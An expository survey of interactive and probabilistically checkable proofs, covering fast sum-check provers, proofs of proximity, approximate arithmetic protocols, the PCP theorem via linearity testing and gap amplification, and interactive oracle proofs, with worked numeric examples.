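A prover whose running time is polynomial in S could still take S³ steps, which is too many for a circuit with a billion gates. In a layer of a million gates, the sum in the layer equation ranges over a trillion pairs b and c, but only about a million terms are nonzero because each gate has only one pair of inputs. Graham Cormode, Michael Mitzenmacher and Justin Thaler used this in 2012 to reduce the prover's time to the order of S log S, since each gate adds a little work in each of the roughly log S rounds. A year later, Thaler's *Time-Optimal Interactive Proofs for Circuit Evaluation* removed the logarithm for circuits with regular wiring, so that the prover's work is a constant multiple of the work of running the circuit.

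The size of that constant still matters. Dao, DeStefano and colleagues (2026) write in *Speeding Up Sum-Check Proving (Extended Version)* that the sum-check prover has become a bottleneck in current proof systems. One of their remedies is an algorithm that needs fewer field multiplications when the summand is a product of many polynomials.

### Verifying without reading the whole input

In GKR, the verifier uses the input only once, to evaluate the input's low-degree extension at a single random point. If someone trustworthy supplied that value, the verifier's time would depend on n only through log S and L. Otherwise, the verifier has to read the whole input, because changing any part of it would usually change the value.

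An *interactive proof of proximity* gives up some accuracy to avoid this. The verifier may look up any symbol of the input but reads only a small part of it. It must accept every valid input and must reject, with high probability, any input that is *ε-far* from valid, meaning that more than a fraction ε of its symbols would have to change to make it valid. There is no guarantee for invalid inputs that are closer than that.

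For example, suppose a prover claims that a text of a million letters consists of two palindromes, one after the other, and says where the first one ends. The verifier picks 300 random positions and compares each letter with its mirror image in the same palindrome. If more than 1% of the letters would have to change to make the claim true, more than 10,000 mirrored pairs must disagree, since changing one letter repairs a pair. Each random position reveals a mismatch with probability above 2%, so the probability that all 300 miss is below 0.3%. The verifier reads at most 600 letters, but it would almost certainly overlook a single misprint.

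Guy Rothblum, Salil Vadhan and Avi Wigderson built on GKR in 2013 to give proofs of proximity for every problem with suitably regular, shallow circuits. The verifier reads roughly 1/ε symbols of the input, but the conversation has length roughly εn. With ε = 1/√n, both are close to √n, so for an input of a trillion symbols the verifier's work is on the order of millions, ignoring smaller factors. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, note that in both known general constructions the verifier can wait until the conversation is over to read any of the input.

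### Proofs about real numbers

Physical simulations and neural networks calculate with real numbers, which computers store in rounded form. A finite field has no useful notion of "nearly equal". For example, 2 and 3 are close, but modulo 101 their halves are 1 and 52. Existing systems therefore usually scale the data, round it to whole numbers and prove that the prover did this rounded computation exactly. The proof does not establish how far the result is from the true answer.

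The proved computation may also differ from the one the prover wanted to run. The sum of several floating-point numbers can depend on the order of addition. Programmers often can't control that order on a graphics processor (GPU), so the same program can give slightly different results on the same machine.

*Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues, 2026) changes the protocol instead of the computation. The verifier tests whether two numbers are close, and both parties may round. This requires two thresholds. The smaller, δ, is the discrepancy the verifier tolerates, and an honest prover can always stay within it. The larger, Δ, is the error in the claimed sum that the verifier should catch. For errors between the two, the verifier may accept or reject.

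The gap between them has to be surprisingly large. In ordinary sum-check, a false claim has to become exactly true at a random challenge, so a near miss doesn't help the prover. If the verifier tolerates small errors, a prover can gradually shrink a large one. Suppose the claimed sum is too high by e, and the challenges are random numbers between 0 and 1. The prover adds e(1 − X) to the true polynomial, which raises its value at 0 by e and leaves its value at 1 unchanged. The check passes, and the error at the challenge r is only e(1 − r). After 30 rounds, the error has typically shrunk by a factor of about 10¹³. The verifier of Bitan and colleagues halves its tolerance in each round, which shrinks the tolerance by a factor of only about 10⁹ over 30 rounds.

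The defence is to make sure that such shrinking is rarely fast. It works best over the complex numbers, with challenges drawn from the *N-th roots of unity*, which are N evenly spaced points on the circle of radius 1 around zero. A polynomial of low degree has few roots, and if it is large somewhere on this circle, it can be tiny only on short arcs near them. For a sum over v variables with degree d in each, the soundness error is at most about

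vd/N + 2ᵛ((v + 1)δ/Δ)^(1/c), where c is roughly 2d.

The first term is the usual one, and the second is the chance that the error shrinks from Δ to the tolerance. Bitan and colleagues calculate that for the inner product of two lists of 2³⁰ numbers, Δ has to be 2¹¹¹ times δ for a soundness error of 1/2, and 2²²⁷ times δ for one below 2⁻³⁰. Both parties therefore have to calculate with 111 or 227 more bits of precision than the accuracy they want to prove, whereas standard double-precision numbers have 53 bits of precision in total. Software can combine several machine words to reach this precision, but this loses some of the speed that makes floating-point hardware attractive.

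Gradual cheating is a bigger problem when a hash function generates the challenges instead of the verifier, as in most non-interactive systems. The prover can then try many messages in each round until one produces a lucky challenge. With the 227-bit setting, the paper's bounds put the chance of a lucky enough challenge between 7% and 15% per try, so a few dozen tries per round would be enough. The paper conjectures that running many copies in parallel would restore security without extra precision.

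### Approximate circuits

Bitan and colleagues left circuits as an open problem. *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic* (Das, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) solved it with an approximate version of GKR. The verifier accepts an honest prover whose output is within Δ₀ of the exact value. If the output is off by more than Δ, the verifier rejects with high probability, whatever the prover does.

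One obstacle was merging two claims into one, because the line through two points on the unit circle leaves the circle, and the error bounds don't hold off the circle. Das and colleagues therefore keep both points. If the prover claims the values a and b for the next layer, the verifier picks a random root of unity λ, and the parties continue with the single claim that the true value at the first point plus λ times the true value at the second equals a + λb. The prover has to send a and b before it learns λ, so it can't choose their errors to cancel. The protocol also labels gates with roots of unity (in the simplest case 1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1), which keeps all its points on the circle.

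The other obstacle was that errors might shrink over many layers. The analysis works backward from the final check against the input, which tolerates an error of 5Δ₀. It determines how large an error must be one step earlier to stay above that limit after rounding, for all but very unlucky challenges. Repeating this back to the output gives the smallest error that the verifier will reliably catch, and Δ₀ must be small enough for this to be at most Δ.

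Each step back multiplies the required error, so the number of extra bits grows roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, which is on the order of L log S. For 10 layers of about a million gates each, sum-check takes up to 600 rounds. At a soundness error of 1/2, the formulas give nearly 29 bits per round, or about 17,000 bits in total. The prover needs only on the order of S log S operations to produce its messages, but each operates on numbers of that length. The prover also can't simply submit its GPU's output, because the guarantee for honest provers applies only to outputs within Δ₀ of the exact value. The 17,000 bits are an upper bound, and a finer analysis might reduce it considerably. Bitan and colleagues got a much better bound for sum-check by tracking the error across all the rounds together instead of allowing for the worst case in each.

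## How can a proof be checked by reading only a few bits of it?

In the protocols described so far, the verifier reads everything the prover sends. A *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP) is a fixed proof string of which the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen symbols. Beame and Re (2004), in *Probablistically Checkable Proofs*, describe how to turn any interactive proof into a PCP by writing down the prover's reply to every possible sequence of challenges. The table is exponentially long, but the verifier looks up only the replies to the challenges it picks.

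Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, convert the protocol for telling two graphs apart into a proof that the verifier can check by reading a single bit. The proof string has one bit for every graph with the same number of points as the two originals, and each bit records which original its graph matches. The verifier shuffles one of the originals as before, but looks up the answer in the string instead of asking a prover. The soundness error is still 1/2. However, for graphs with 20 points, the string has 2¹⁹⁰ bits, more than 10⁵⁷.

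### Random bits and proof queries

A problem is in the class PCP[r, q] if a polynomial-time verifier can check its "yes" answers using at most a constant times r random bits and reading at most a constant times q bits of the proof. Both r and q may depend on n, the length of the claim. If the claim is true, some proof string makes the verifier always accept. If the claim is false, the verifier rejects every proof string with probability at least 1/2. The verifier chooses which bits to read before it sees any of them.

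The number of random bits limits the useful length of the string. With r random bits there are 2ʳ possible outcomes, and the verifier reads at most q positions for each, so it can read at most q·2ʳ different positions across all outcomes. If r is proportional to log n and q is constant, this limit is polynomial in n. If r is a power of n, the string may be exponentially long.

### Provers who cannot talk to each other

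PCPs grew out of work on proofs with several provers, which Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser, Joe Kilian and Avi Wigderson introduced in 1988. The provers may agree on a strategy beforehand, but once the questions start they can't communicate or hear what the verifier asks the others. MIP is the class of problems whose "yes" answers such provers can establish.

Unlike a written string, a single prover can adapt each answer to earlier questions. The verifier can prevent this by using two provers. It asks the first prover for all the bits it wants to read, then asks the second for one of those bits, chosen at random. The second prover sees only that question, so its possible answers amount to a fixed string. If any of the first prover's k answers differs from this string, the verifier notices with probability at least 1/k, and repetition makes detection almost certain. Lance Fortnow, John Rompel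 and Michael Sipser showed that several provers can establish exactly the claims that a fixed string can, if the verifier may use polynomially many random bits and queries.

In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols* (1990), Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that MIP = NEXP. A polynomial-time verifier can therefore check claims whose ordinary written proofs are exponentially long. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm. Nobody has yet proved this for any problem in IP, because IP = PSPACE and P = PSPACE has not been ruled out.

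A typical claim in NEXP is that an exponentially long formula, which a small circuit generates clause by clause, has a satisfying assignment. The proof string contains the low-degree extension of the assignment. Sum-check reduces checking that every clause holds to checking a few values of this extension at random points, which the verifier reads from the string. The verifier also has to test that the string is close to a low-degree polynomial, because the soundness of sum-check depends on that.

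### One reliable PC and a herd of supercomputers

Babai, Fortnow and colleagues (1991), in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time*, scaled this method down to computations that people might run. For any ε > 0, a prover can turn the record of a computation of length N into a proof string in time N¹⁺ᵋ, and the verifier can check it in time (log N)^(O(1/ε)). The verifier's bound is *polylogarithmic*, meaning a fixed power of log N, and log N is small even when N is very large (about 50, in base 2, for a quadrillion). But the exponent rises as ε falls, so a shorter string makes the check slower.

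The paper describes one PC monitoring many supercomputers, which may run faulty software on untested hardware. Only the PC has to be reliable. The same checker works for every problem, so a manufacturer could build it into hardware and test it thoroughly once.

A verifier this fast can't read the whole input. If the prover changes one bit of a trillion-bit input and gives a correct proof about the altered input, a verifier that samples a few thousand bits will almost certainly miss the change. The input, the output and the description of the task must therefore be encoded with an error-correcting code, such as the Reed-Solomon code, so that changing even one bit of the original changes a large fraction of the encoding. If the verifier accepts with probability above 1%, then what it was given is within 1% of the encoding of a unique true claim. Encoding takes nearly linear time, and someone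 the verifier trusts has to do or check it. A short theorem with a long proof doesn't need this encoding, because the verifier can read the whole theorem.

The prover doesn't have to write out the whole string. Babai and colleagues suggest that a program could compute each bit when the verifier requests it. Such a program might change its answers depending on earlier questions, so the verifier would also ask a separately run copy a randomly chosen question, as with two provers. Kilian and Micali later used cryptography to commit a single prover to one string.

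### The PCP theorem

The verifier of 1991 reads more bits as the computation gets longer. In 1992, Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra, followed by Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy, brought the number down to a constant. Their result is the *PCP theorem*:

NP = PCP[log n, 1].

Every problem in NP has a verifier that uses on the order of log n random bits and reads a constant number of bits, the same for every problem, from a proof string of polynomial length. The verifier always accepts the correct string for a true claim, and it rejects any string for a false claim with probability at least 1/2. In principle, someone could rewrite the 61.6-gigabyte export of the Riemann proof so that a verifier would read no more bits of it than of a one-page proof rewritten the same way.

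It is easy to prove that PCP[log n, 1] contains nothing outside NP, because an ordinary verifier can read the whole string and try all the polynomially many outcomes of the coin flips. The difficulty in proving the theorem is constructing the strings.

### A complete proof of a weaker theorem

It is much easier to prove that every problem in NP is in PCP[poly(n), 1], where poly(n) stands for some power of n. The verifier still reads a constant number of bits, but from an exponentially long string. *PCP based on Linearity Testing* (Hansen and Rasmussen, 2010) gives the whole argument.

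It concerns systems of quadratic equations in which every variable is 0 or 1 and addition is modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0. Deciding whether such a system has a solution is as hard as any problem in NP, because the equations can describe the gates of any circuit (z = xy makes z the AND of x and y). Here is a small system:

u₁u₂ + u₃ = 1
u₂u₃ + u₁ = 1
u₁u₃ + u₂ = 1

Its solutions are the assignments with exactly two ones. Suppose the prover knows the solution u = (1, 0, 1). A verifier that read only a few bits of a long solution would learn very little, so the prover writes out two tables instead:

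- The table f has an entry for every list r of n bits, namely f(r) = r₁u₁ + … + rₙuₙ. It contains the sum of every possible selection of variables.
- The table g has an entry for every n × n matrix T of bits, namely the sum of all the terms Tᵢⱼuᵢuⱼ. It contains the sum of every possible selection of products.

For u = (1, 0, 1), the value of f(r) is r₁ + r₃:

| r | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
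|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f(r) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The table g has 2⁹ = 512 entries. Since uᵢuᵢ = uᵢ, single variables also count as products, so the left-hand side of every equation is an entry of g. If the verifier could trust the tables, it could check an equation with one query. Most of the work goes into making sure the tables have the right form.

### The linearity test

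An honest f is *linear*, which means that f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all lists x and y, where x + y adds the lists bit by bit. The verifier picks x and y at random and checks this equation, which takes three queries. Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised this test. If the prover changes the last entry of the table above from 0 to 1, 18 of the 64 pairs (x, y) fail.

In general, if the test passes with probability ρ, some linear table agrees with f on at least a fraction ρ of the entries. To prove this, let F be f with every 0 replaced by 1 and every 1 by −1. The test passes if F(x)F(y)F(x + y) = 1 and fails if this product is −1, so the average of the product over all pairs (x, y) is 2ρ − 1.

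Let χₐ be the linear table for the list a, rewritten in the same way. The correlation of F with χₐ, written F̂(a), is the average of F(x)χₐ(x) over all x. It equals the fraction of entries where the two tables agree minus the fraction where they differ. Two different linear tables agree on exactly half their entries, so their correlation is 0. The 2ⁿ linear tables are therefore like perpendicular axes, and F is the sum of F̂(a)χₐ over all a. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of the F̂(a) add up to 1.

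Now write each factor of F(x)F(y)F(x + y) as such a sum and multiply out. Every term averages to zero unless the same a occurs in all three factors, which leaves

2ρ − 1 = Σ F̂(a)³ ≤ max F̂(a) · Σ F̂(a)² = max F̂(a).

So some linear table has a correlation of at least 2ρ − 1 with F and agrees with F on at least a fraction ρ of the entries. In the altered table, the test passes for 46 of the 64 pairs, or 72%, and the nearest linear table agrees with 7 of the 8 entries.

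### Reading a table that may contain errors

The linearity test can't rule out a few wrong entries, and a cheating prover would put them where the verifier will look. To find the value that f(r) should have, the verifier picks a random list s and computes f(r + s) + f(s). Each of these two positions is uniformly random on its own, so if a fraction δ of the entries is wrong, the result is wrong with probability at most 2δ for any r. This is called *self-correction*. In the altered table, a verifier that wants f(111) and picks s = 100 gets f(011) + f(100) = 1 + 1 = 0, which is the original value.

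Self-correction is most important for g, because the remaining checks use only a small and predictable part of that table.

### Checking the products and the equations

At this point the verifier knows that f is close to the linear table for some list u, and that g is close to the linear table for some matrix W. It does not yet know that the entries of W are the products uᵢuⱼ. To check this, it picks two random lists r and s and tests whether

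f(r) · f(s) = g(rsᵀ),

where rsᵀ is the matrix with entries rᵢsⱼ. For honest tables, both sides are the sum of all the terms rᵢsⱼuᵢuⱼ. If W is wrong, it differs from the matrix of products by some nonzero matrix D, and the test fails whenever r·(Ds) = 1. As in Freivalds' test, Ds is nonzero with probability at least 1/2. If it is nonzero, r·(Ds) is 1 with probability exactly 1/2. Each run therefore exposes a false W with probability at least 1/4.

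Finally, the verifier flips a coin for each equation, adds up the equations that got heads, and reads the left-hand side of the sum from g. If it picks the first two equations of the example, it should find that u₁u₂ + u₃ + u₂u₃ + u₁ = 0, and the honest table gives 0 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 0. If u violates at least one equation, the summed equation fails with probability 1/2.

Adding a fourth equation, u₁ + u₂ + u₃ = 1, shows how the checks catch a false claim. The system now has no solution, because any solution to the first three equations has exactly two variables equal to 1. A prover that keeps u = (1, 0, 1) violates only the new equation and is caught whenever the verifier's coin selects it, which happens half the time. Another prover might fill in g as if all three variables were 1 but the product of any two different variables were 0. All four equations then appear to hold, so the last check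 always passes. But if f is the table for u = (1, 1, 1), the product check fails for 3/8 of the pairs (r, s). For example, when r = 100 and s = 010, f(r)f(s) is 1, but the entry of g for u₁u₂ is 0.

Hansen and Rasmussen repeat each part until it fails with probability at most 0.1. There are four parts (the linearity tests, self-correction, the product check and the equation check), so a false claim passes with probability at most 0.4. About 2,300 runs of the linearity test are enough to detect a table that is more than 0.1% away from linear, and the verifier reads roughly 14,000 bits in total for the two tables and all the checks. This saves no reading with three variables, since both tables together have only 520 entries. With 1,000 variables, the verifier still reads roughly 14,000 bits, but the number of entries in g has about 301,000 digits.

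### Proofs about proofs

Tables of this size are manageable if the claim is tiny. As *Short Locally Testable Codes and Proofs* notes, the original proof of the PCP theorem uses them for its "inner verifier". It uses an algebraic PCP for the large claim.

In the algebraic PCP, the prover writes out the low-degree extension of a satisfying assignment together with some auxiliary polynomials. This proof has polynomial length, the verifier uses on the order of log n random bits, and the soundness error shrinks as n grows (Harsha and Saptharishi, 2010, *Query reduction via robust PCP composition*). But the verifier must read polylogarithmically many symbols, and each symbol comes from an alphabet of polynomial size instead of being a single bit.

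*Composition* reduces the number of bits the verifier reads. After flipping its coins, the outer verifier only has to read some symbols and do a short computation on them. Instead of reading them all, it can check a second PCP for the claim that this computation would accept. The prover doesn't know the coin flips, so the full string contains one such inner proof for each of the polynomially many outcomes. Composing the algebraic PCP with itself reduces the number of bits read from a power of log n to a power of log log n. The exponentially long tables for a claim of that size are shorter than n when n is large, so a last composition with the tables leaves a constant number of bits to read. The string stays polynomial in length, and its alphabet shrinks to single bits. Each composition reduces the probability of rejecting a false claim by at most a constant factor.

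All the inner proofs must refer to the same outer string, or the prover could make up a different string for each outcome. The inner verifier therefore samples the outer string as well. It reads only a few bits, so it would overlook a single wrong bit. The outer PCP must therefore be *robust*, which means that if the claim is false, the symbols the outer verifier selects are usually far from anything it would accept.

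### Gap amplification

The algebraic proof first achieves a large chance of catching a lie, then reduces the amount of reading. *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification* (Dinur, 2007) starts with a verifier that reads very little, then raises its chance of catching a lie. One example is the problem of colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no line joins two points of the same colour. The proof string is the colouring itself, and the verifier picks a random line and reads the colours at its two ends. If the graph has no valid colouring, every proof string leaves at least one line with the same colour at both ends, but in a graph with a million lines the verifier may have only a one in a million chance of picking such a line.

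Dinur's *gap* is the smallest fraction of constraints that any assignment violates, which is also the probability that the verifier rejects the best possible false proof. Each round of the construction turns the graph into a larger one, with more complicated constraints on its lines, and at least doubles the gap until it reaches a fixed constant. The round has three steps:

1. *Preprocessing* adds lines without real constraints, so that every point has the same number d of lines and short random walks spread quickly through the whole graph.
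2. *Powering* replaces the lines with walks of t steps. The symbol at each point now lists a colour for every point within about t/2 steps, and the constraint for a walk compares the lists at its two ends with each other and with the old constraints.
3. *Composition* encodes these large symbols in a small alphabet and adds an inner proof for each constraint.

| Step | Gap | Alphabet | Size of the graph |
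|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Falls by at most a constant factor | Unchanged | Grows by a constant factor |
| Powering | Grows by a factor of about √t, up to a limit | Grows from K symbols to about K^(d^(t/2)) | Number of lines grows by a factor of dᵗ⁻¹ |
| Composition | Falls by at most a constant factor | Returns to a fixed size | Grows by a constant factor |

Powering helps because a walk of t steps is much more likely than a single line to include a violated constraint. If t is a large enough constant, this gain outweighs the losses in the other two steps. A graph with a million lines needs about 20 rounds. The number of rounds is proportional to log n, so multiplying the size by a constant in each round keeps it polynomial, but it can still be impractically large. If the constant were 1,000, 20 rounds would multiply the size by 10⁶⁰.

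Guruswami, Opršal and Sandeep, in *Revisiting Alphabet Reduction in Dinur’s PCP*, simplified the composition step by encoding the large symbols directly.

### Three bits, and the limits of approximation

In 1997, Johan Håstad reduced the number of queries to three. The verifier reads three bits and checks whether their sum modulo 2 has a prescribed value. For any small ε > 0, it accepts the correct string for a true claim with probability at least 1 − ε, and any string for a false claim with probability at most 1/2 + ε. This kind of check cannot have perfect completeness, meaning that it always accepts the correct string for a true claim, unless P = NP, because Gaussian elimination can determine in polynomial time whether all the equations have a common solution.

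The PCP theorem is equivalent to a statement about how hard it is to find approximate solutions. A verifier with on the order of log n random bits has only polynomially many possible checks, each a constraint on a few bits. Some string satisfies all of them if the claim is true, and no string satisfies more than half if it is false. An algorithm that could estimate the largest satisfiable fraction well enough would therefore solve every problem in NP. Conversely, if a reduction produces constraints with such a gap, an assignment to their variables can serve as the proof string, and the verifier checks a random constraint. Håstad's test gives an exact threshold for formulas made of three-variable OR-clauses: satisfying more than 7/8 of the clauses is NP-hard in general, even if nearly all of them can be satisfied together, and a random assignment already satisfies 7/8 on average. The Unique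 Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002, concerns constraints on pairs of variables in which each value of one variable allows exactly one value of the other. It states that, for a large enough alphabet, it is NP-hard to tell systems where almost all the constraints can hold together from systems where almost none can. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture, with a Lean formalization, and OpenAI released the proof on 6 October 2026 in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026). Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that the result makes many optimization problems NP-hard to approximate even slightly better than a standard method, semidefinite programming, does. It does not reduce the work a weak verifier must do to check a computation.

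### How long the string has to be

For delegation, the length of the proof string matters as much as the number of queries, because the prover has to compute the whole string. Alexander Polishchuk and Daniel Spielman reduced the length to n¹⁺ᵋ in 1994. Dinur's method later reduced it to n times a power of log n, still with a constant number of queries. The construction started from a PCP by Eli Ben-Sasson and Sudan whose gap was already 1 over a power of log n, so it needed only about log log n rounds of amplification.

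*Constant-Query PCPs of length O(n log n)* (Gay and Jeronimo, 30 November 2026) gives the shortest construction known. For a circuit with n gates and wires, the string has on the order of n log n bits. Encoding the gates takes only on the order of n bits, and the extra factor of log n comes entirely from the wiring. The verifier must make sure that the output of each gate arrives at the right inputs, but its checks are local and can't follow a wire across the circuit. The prover therefore moves the values to their destinations by swapping neighbouring ones over about log n rounds, and records every round.

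Gay and Jeronimo call the constants in their bounds "astronomical". Their verifier spends polynomial time preprocessing the circuit, and they don't know whether it could run in polylogarithmic time, as the 1991 checker does. No one yet knows whether a PCP with a constant number of queries can have length proportional to n, although this length is possible if the prover and the verifier can interact.

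## What is gained by letting the verifier talk to the prover and read only parts of each message?

The prover writes a PCP before the verifier flips any coins, so it must contain an answer to every challenge the verifier might pick. If the two can talk, the prover can wait for the challenge and write only the part that answers it. An *interactive oracle proof* (IOP) is a conversation in which the prover sends long proof strings and the verifier reads a few symbols of each. *Interactive Oracle Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and Spooner, 2016) introduced the model. Reingold and colleagues independently developed it while working on their delegation protocol, and called it a "probabilistically checkable interactive proof".

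### Rounds, length and queries

In each round of an IOP, the verifier sends a message and the prover replies with a proof string. The verifier may query that string then or in any later round. After the last round, the verifier accepts or rejects. In a *public-coin* IOP, the verifier sends only random bits and makes all its queries at the end.

Researchers compare IOPs by the number of rounds, the proof length (the total length of the prover's messages), the number of proof queries, and the running times of the prover and the verifier. An interactive proof is an IOP whose verifier reads every message in full. A PCP is an IOP with a single round in which the verifier's message is empty. Yael Kalai and Ran Raz had already studied a mixture of the two in 2008, in which the prover sends one long string and then takes part in an ordinary interactive proof.

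Letting the verifier talk to the prover can make proofs much shorter and the prover much faster than with PCPs. It doesn't let a polynomial-time verifier check more claims, since IOPs and PCPs can both establish exactly the claims in NEXP.

### Writing only what the verifier asks for

The saving is easiest to see in composition, where a PCP must contain one inner proof for every outcome of the outer verifier's coin flips. Suppose the outer string has a million bits, the outer verifier flips 20 coins, and each inner proof has 1,000 bits. There are 2²⁰ outcomes, so the full PCP has about 1.05 billion bits.

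In an IOP, the prover sends the outer string, the verifier announces its 20 coin flips, and the prover writes only the inner proof those flips select. The outer string and inner proof total 1,001,000 bits. Announcing the coins does no harm, because the prover can no longer change the outer string.

Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues combined this with a new form of sum-check in *Interactive Oracle Proofs with Constant Rate and Query Complexity*. In the ordinary protocol, the verifier reads each of the prover's polynomials in full, which takes time proportional to the degree. Their verifier only samples the polynomials, so the degrees can be much higher. This gives a three-round IOP for the claim that some input makes a circuit of n gates output 1. Its length is proportional to n, and the verifier reads a constant number of bits.

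No known PCP with a constant number of queries is that short, and even the one by Gay and Jeronimo is longer by a factor of about log n. For a program that runs for T steps, their PCP has on the order of T(log T)² bits, while the three-round IOP has on the order of T log T.

A drawback of interaction is that simply repeating the protocol to reduce the soundness error makes the proof longer. A PCP verifier can test the same string again with fresh coins, but an IOP prover has already seen the old coins and must write new strings in reply to the new ones.

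### A Fibonacci record as a polynomial

In many IOPs, the first proof string encodes a step-by-step record of the computation. Take a program that computes Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. It starts with a(0) = a(1) = 1, and the prover claims that a(5) = 8. The record is

1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8.

Modulo 101, exactly one polynomial of degree at most 5 takes these values at x = 0, 1, …, 5:

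f(x) = 53x⁵ + 34x⁴ + 70x³ + 20x² + 25x + 1.

The prover's string lists the values of f at all 101 points of the field. After the record, the string continues with 8, 95 and 46. These values no longer follow the Fibonacci sequence, but they make the encoding redundant enough for sampling to reveal errors.

The rule a(i+2) = a(i+1) + a(i) now becomes a statement about the polynomial

R(x) = f(x + 2) − f(x + 1) − f(x).

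The record obeys the rule if R is zero at x = 0, 1, 2 and 3. Elsewhere R can have any value (R(4), for instance, is −5). A polynomial is zero at those four points exactly when it is a multiple of

Z(x) = x(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3).

The honest prover's R is indeed a multiple of Z, and the quotient is q(x) = R(x)/Z(x) = 48x + 14.

A record of six zeros also satisfies the rule, so the verifier must check that f is 1 at x = 0 and x = 1, and 8 at x = 5. The polynomial B(x) = 66x² + 35x + 1 has those values at those points, so f does too exactly when f − B is a multiple of x(x − 1)(x − 5). Here the quotient is b(x) = 53x² + 49x + 99.

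The prover doesn't have to send q and b as separate strings, because the verifier can compute their values from f. At x = 10, it reads f(10) = 95, f(11) = 74 and f(12) = 77, so R(10) = 77 − 74 − 95 = −92, which is 9 modulo 101. Z(10) is 5,040, or 91 modulo 101. Dividing 9 by 91 modulo 101 gives q(10) = 90. The formula for q gives the same value, since 48 × 10 + 14 = 494, which is 90 modulo 101.

So a(5) = 8 if f has degree at most 5, q at most 1, and b at most 2.

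Now suppose the prover claims that a(5) = 9 and encodes the record 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 9. The rule fails only at the last step, where R(3) = 9 − 5 − 3 = 1. But Z(3) is 0, so R is not a multiple of Z. At the 97 points where Z is not zero, the quotient is

32x + 57 + 17/(x − 3).

A polynomial of degree at most 1 can agree with this quotient at no more than two points. One false step in the record therefore makes the quotient differ from every permitted polynomial in at least 95 of the 97 points.

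For a record of a million steps, the prover might list f at eight million points. A single false step would leave the quotient different from every permitted polynomial at about seven eighths of those points. Computing Z(x) as above would take the verifier a million multiplications, so practical systems place the steps at the powers of an element g with gᴺ = 1, where N is the number of steps, instead of at 0, 1, 2 and so on. The product of x − gⁱ over all N steps is then xᴺ − 1, which takes about 20 squarings to compute for a million steps. The verifier divides out the factors for the last two steps, where the rule doesn't apply.

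The verifier must still test the degrees without reading all of f, and the prover usually has to send more strings to make this possible. The verifier can save work by picking two random numbers α and β after the prover has sent f, and testing only the combination f + αq + βb (with an adjustment for the different degree limits). If any of the three tables is far from what it should be, the combination almost certainly is too. A PCP would need a separate set of test strings for every pair (α, β), which means 10,201 sets modulo 101 and about 5 × 10³⁶ in the field of 2⁶¹ − 1 elements.

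### Sending little more than the witness

A record of every step can be much longer than the evidence for the claim. To show that a graph has a valid colouring with three colours, the prover only needs to state the colour of each point. This list of colours is an ordinary written proof, called the *witness*. Checking it requires looking at every line, and a graph with a million points can have almost 500 billion lines. Most short PCPs and IOPs encode the whole check, so their length grows with the number of lines.

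Ron-Zewi and Rothblum (2023), in *Local Proofs Approaching the Witness Length*, reduced the proof length to (1 + γ)n bits for an n-bit witness and any constant γ > 0. The numbers of rounds and queries are constant, though the number of queries rises as γ falls. The method works for claims whose witness a program can check in polynomial time with very little memory, including graph colouring and the satisfiability of Boolean formulas.

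For a formula whose clauses each contain three variables, a simple version goes as follows:

1. The prover sends the witness w in an error-correcting code that adds only a fraction γ/2 to its length. Such a code can't support the multiplications that a check usually needs.
2. The two parties run a form of sum-check on the claim that w satisfies the formula. This leaves claims about three values of the low-degree extension of w. The verifier hasn't looked at w yet, and the prover never writes out the extension, which would be far too long.
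3. Each of the three values is a weighted sum of the bits of w, with weights that the verifier knows. If the bits are arranged in a square of √n rows and √n columns, each weight is a row weight times a column weight.
4. The prover adds up the encoded rows with their row weights and sends the result, which has one entry per column. The verifier checks that this message has the right form, picks a random column of the encoded square, reads it, and compares its weighted sum with the prover's entry. The code ensures that a false message is wrong in a constant fraction of the columns.
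5. The verifier multiplies the entries by the column weights and adds them up to get the value it wanted.

The messages after the first are roughly √n long, small compared with n. The verifier also reads roughly √n symbols, and composition reduces this number to a constant.

PCPs almost certainly can't match this. Lance Fortnow and Rahul Santhanam showed that if satisfiability had PCPs whose length was bounded by a fixed power of the witness length, then unsatisfiable formulas would, roughly speaking, have short written proofs too. Complexity theorists consider this very unlikely.

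It is less clear than it seemed in 2023 whether an IOP could be much shorter than the witness. Oded Goldreich and Johan Håstad had shown that if the prover sends only b bits in a public-coin proof with a constant number of rounds, an algorithm can decide the claim in about 2ᵇ steps. Ron-Zewi and Rothblum combined this with a conjecture that satisfiability takes nearly 2ⁿ steps when the clauses are long enough, and concluded that a length of (1 + γ)n was close to optimal. In October 2026, OpenAI released an algorithm that refutes the conjecture. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that for any fixed clause length, the algorithm's exponent is on the order of n log log n/√(log n), which falls below any fixed fraction of n as n grows. The protocol still works, but the main assumption behind the argument that it can't be shortened much is false.

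### Provers that keep pace with the computation

A short proof can still take a long time to produce. The prover in the protocol above runs in polynomial time, but the polynomial is large. In *Proving as Fast as Computing* (2021), Ron-Zewi and Rothblum used their method of switching between codes to build a prover whose Boolean circuit is at most a constant times the size of the original circuit.

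Making the prover this small is difficult because sum-check needs a large field. For a table of n bits, sum-check takes log n rounds, and each round adds an error of about 1/|F|, so the field must have more than log n elements. Each operation in such a field takes more than a constant number of bit operations, so the total grows faster than linearly in n.

Athamnah, Ron-Zewi and Rothblum (2025), in *Linear Prover IOPs in Log Star Rounds*, solve this by starting with a small field and moving to a larger one in each round. The table halves each time, so the prover can afford more expensive arithmetic on what is left. If round i uses a field of about 2ⁱ elements and a multiplication takes i² bit operations, the total work is proportional to

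n(1/2 + 4/4 + 9/8 + 16/16 + …) = 6n.

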